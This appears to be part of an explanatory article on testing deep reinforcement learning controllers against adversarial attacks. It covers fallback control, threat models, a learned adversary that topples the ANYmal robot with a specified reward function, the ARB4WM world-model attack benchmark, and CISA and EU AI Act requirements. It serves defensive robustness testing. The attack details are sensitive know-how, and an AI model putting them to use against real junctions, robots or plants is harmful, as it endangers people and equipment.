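After an alarm, something still has to control the equipment. A house battery is the easiest case because it can sit idle while the house draws power as if it had no battery. A data centre can run its cooling at full power, which wastes energy but protects the servers.

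A junction can switch to a fixed-time plan, but in the Cologne study this plan caused longer waits than twenty false vehicles per lane did. If every alarm triggered the switch, an attacker could do more harm by setting off the alarm than by misleading the policy. A better fallback might be to ignore reports from only the suspect approach and give that approach a fixed share of green time.

Other equipment cannot be paused safely. Shutting down a power grid causes the blackout that the attacker may want, and a drone in the air has to keep flying or land. Holding the last command helps only briefly if the process is unstable. For example, an error that grows by 10% at each step doubles in about seven steps.

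A conventional controller can take over, but it would also act wrongly if it used the same false reading. The fallback therefore needs its own sensor, or at least a reading that arrives by a different route. For example, a drone whose satellite signal is spoofed might descend using its air-pressure sensor and a downward camera instead. Where the process is slow, as at the ENEOS plant, operators can take over.

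The software also has to decide when to give control back. If it does so as soon as the readings look normal, an attacker can pause and then strike again, as the learned jammer did. Waiting longer makes this tactic less useful, but it keeps the equipment on a less efficient controller for longer after every false alarm.

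## How should a controller be tested before it is trusted?

Testing with weak attacks can make filters, shields and adversarial training look more effective than they are. A test can also make them look less effective than they are by giving the attacker powers that nobody would have at a real junction or plant.

### What a convincing test contains

A test should start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can observe and change, and through which real channels. Without one, the test may assume an attacker with unrealistic powers. At the Cologne junction, a white-box attacker who could change every reading caused more than three times the wait that a realistic attacker caused.

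The perturbation budget should be stated in physical units, such as vehicles, metres or degrees, so that an engineer can judge whether a sensor or an intruder could produce the error. In the left-turn experiments, a budget of 0.05 may mean an error of 10 metres in the position of an oncoming car.

Testers then need several attackers, starting with a trivial one. In Cologne, only the crude attack, which always reported the longest possible queue, showed that an attacker needs no knowledge of the controller.

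Testing a controller against a learned adversary helps avoid overestimating its robustness. Random noise barely affected the simulated Ant robot, while the strongest learned attack made its return negative.

If the controller has a defence, the test should also include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. The shield that stopped most of the original attacks on a simulated humanoid robot did much worse against attacks found with the shield in place. Saleh and colleagues likewise recommend testing defences for the Cologne junction against an attacker that reacts to them.

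Testing one trained network is not enough, because training is partly random. The main Cologne controller did worse under attack than all five others trained the same way.

The test should count safety violations as well as return. In the voltage study, the attack that lowered the reward less caused more violations. The test should also report the controller's performance without an attack, because a controller that is barely better than random, like one in the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, has little performance to lose.

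More test runs give a more precise answer, but only for the kind of disturbance tested. If a fraction p of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

Completing 1,000 test runs without a failure is good evidence that a controller fails in fewer than 0.3% of such runs, but it doesn't show how the controller would handle disturbances that an attacker has chosen to cause harm.

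### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and gave it four standard push tests in simulation. The forces reached 100 newtons in each direction, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. None of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limits made the robot fall every time.

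The adversary was a neural network trained with PPO, which chose a new disturbance at every step based on the robot's state. To make the robot fall, it received this reward at each step:

r = −1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5·Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/limitⱼ − 1)

The −1 applies for as long as the robot stays up, so the adversary does best by making it fall quickly. The value g rises from −1 when the robot is standing to 1 when it is lying down, ωₓ and ω_y are the speeds at which its body rolls and pitches, and τⱼ is the torque of motor j. These extra terms reward the adversary for tilting, shaking or overloading the robot, so it can learn before it first causes a fall.

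An adversary trained only to lower the controller's reward never toppled the robot, because a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, while a fallen one receives a reward of zero. As in the driving studies, an adversary that only minimises return can miss important accidents.

Without further limits, the adversary also tended to jump between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a training penalty on how sharply the network's output changed with its input. This produced smooth sequences of small disturbances.

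Their main target was a much tougher controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in real underground environments. They chose three channels based on experience in the field:

| Channel | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Walking command | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and 0.5 radians per second of turning |
| Robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
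| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

The test left out the joint sensors because modern ones have negligible errors. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum. The 3° limit is realistic, since the robot's own estimate was off by almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

Within these limits, attacks on any two channels could topple the robot in simulation, but attacks on only one could not, so engineers who tested one channel at a time would have passed this controller.

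On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. The attack destabilised the robot on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and they stopped the run just before the robot fell. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, neither the real robot nor the simulated one fell.

The agreement in both cases suggests that the simulator was accurate enough to find real weaknesses. But these were example runs, so they don't give a failure rate. The 2° test also used a weakened version of the 3° attack, and an adversary trained for 2° might have found another way to topple the robot.

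Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. Using it much more often can make a controller too cautious. They trained new adversaries against the retrained controller, but these failed even with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, while an operator added further disturbances by hand. The retrained robot also coped better on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. Its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on four kinds of terrain, so the extra robustness had little effect on normal walking.

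However, one round of retraining may fix only the weakness that the adversary found. In another simulation, Shi and colleagues started with a controller trained without sideways pushes. Retraining made it resist pushes from one side, but a second adversary toppled it from the other. After a second round of retraining, it resisted pushes from both sides.

People were much worse than a learned adversary at finding such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simple controller in simulation with a joystick, and only three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for an average of 4 to 11.5 seconds per attack. A learned adversary that could change its output only five times a second needed 1.4 seconds to topple it.

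The method also toppled a simulated robot from another manufacturer that had no neural network. Its controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements from a physical model. An operator could therefore test a conventional controller the same way before deciding whether a learned one adds risk.

### Controllers that learn a model of the world

Some controllers learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Controllers in the Dreamer family train their policies on runs simulated by this model. They compress each camera image into an internal state that also carries information from earlier images, so one false image can affect both the current action and later actions.

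The benchmark *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) tested four Dreamer-style controllers on 20 simulated tasks. Ten involved a robot arm, and the other ten were mostly balancing, walking and reaching. The attacker had the controller's weights and altered its input images with FGSM or ten steps of PGD.

Each score is the average performance over a range of perturbation budgets. If a controller succeeds 100%, 60% and 20% of the time at three evenly spaced budgets, starting from zero, it scores 0.6. These are the results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four on average:

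| Aim of the attack | Robot arm | Balancing, walking and reaching |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal performance) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Change the policy's action | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Make the action more random | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lower the estimate of future reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Shift the internal state | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 |

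The benchmark's overall averages for this controller, 0.61 and 0.45, include the random noise. The averages for the five real attacks are lower, at 0.56 and 0.38.

The main new finding for testers is that the most damaging target for an attack varies. The usual approach, changing the policy's action as much as possible, was the most damaging in only 12 of the 80 combinations of controller and task. Lowering the estimate of future reward was the most damaging in 32, and making the action more random was in 28. An attack on the reward estimate failed against the PPO humanoid described earlier. This type of attack may work better here because the policy and the estimate use the same internal state, so an image that corrupts one also tends to corrupt the other.

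The timing of the attacks also mattered. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score across the five attacks was 0.52 when every image was false, 0.71 when only the first half of the run was attacked, and 0.78 when only the second half was. Attacking every fourth image barely lowered the score, to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that persist in the controller's memory. That is plausible, but an early attack also leaves the equipment in a bad position and has more time to reduce the score. Comparing R2-Dreamer with a controller that has no memory would help separate these effects.

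The benchmark also tests defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker accounts for the defence when calculating the false image. Compressing or filtering the images recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored the defence, but less when the attack was adaptive. Filtering helped least on a pole-balancing task, perhaps because it blurs the thin pole the controller has to track.

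ARB4WM is therefore strong on the choice of attackers but weak on realism. Its budgets limit changes to pixels, and the attacker can alter the whole image. It measures return and success but does not count safety violations. The 20 repeats of each test are separate runs, not separately trained controllers, so small differences between the four designs may be due to chance in training.

### What authorities ask for

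In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, including reinforcement learning.

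The agencies want operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real control hardware, and only then in production. Shi and colleagues' method fits this sequence well, since they searched for failures in simulation and then tried the worst ones on the robot.

The agencies advise operators to log the system's inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behaviour, and restrict how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch.

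The guidance mentions adversarial manipulation only briefly. It warns that attackers can manipulate AI data and models to bypass safety measures, and it tells operators to include "adversarial inputs or data poisoning" in their threat models. In an example about predictive maintenance, it also recommends regular red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The agencies do not specify which attacks to try, how strong to make them, or what result would be good enough.

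Similar demands will become binding for some controllers in the European Union. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, with measures against adversarial examples and poisoned data or models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I.

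Whether Article 15 will apply to a DRL controller depends mostly on whether the controller is a "safety component". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, among the high-risk uses. Under the 2026 regulation, a system meant only to optimise performance or provide automation has no safety function, so a policy that just saves cooling energy would seem not to qualify. However, the new definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a policy that controls a valve in a hazardous plant might still qualify.

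The regulation moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Models of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear from the regulation's explanation of this exemption whether retraining a policy counts as a significant design change.

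### What present tests can show

A test can show how long drivers wait when an attacker adds ten false vehicles per lane, or whether a robot falls when its orientation estimate is off by 3°. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not specify how many false vehicles a junction must withstand. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards and measurement methods that would address them.

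Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. For now, a supplier and an operator have to agree between themselves on the attacks to test, the limits and the acceptable damage.

The agencies' advice to keep a human in the loop is also hard to apply to controllers as fast as those in radio networks. Tests of such controllers have to cover the automatic limits that replace human approval. The 97 volunteers failed to topple the robot, which suggests that red teaming by people alone may find few weaknesses.

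CISA and its partners also ask operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. Nobody has a figure for how often DRL controllers are attacked, because no attacks have been recorded in the field. An operator can measure how many false alarms a detector raises each day but cannot yet estimate what share of its alarms would be real.

The fallback is easier to test, and operators should test it under the same attack as the policy. In Cologne, the fixed-time plan used as a fallback delayed drivers more than the attack did. An operator who checked only that the switch to that plan worked would have approved it.
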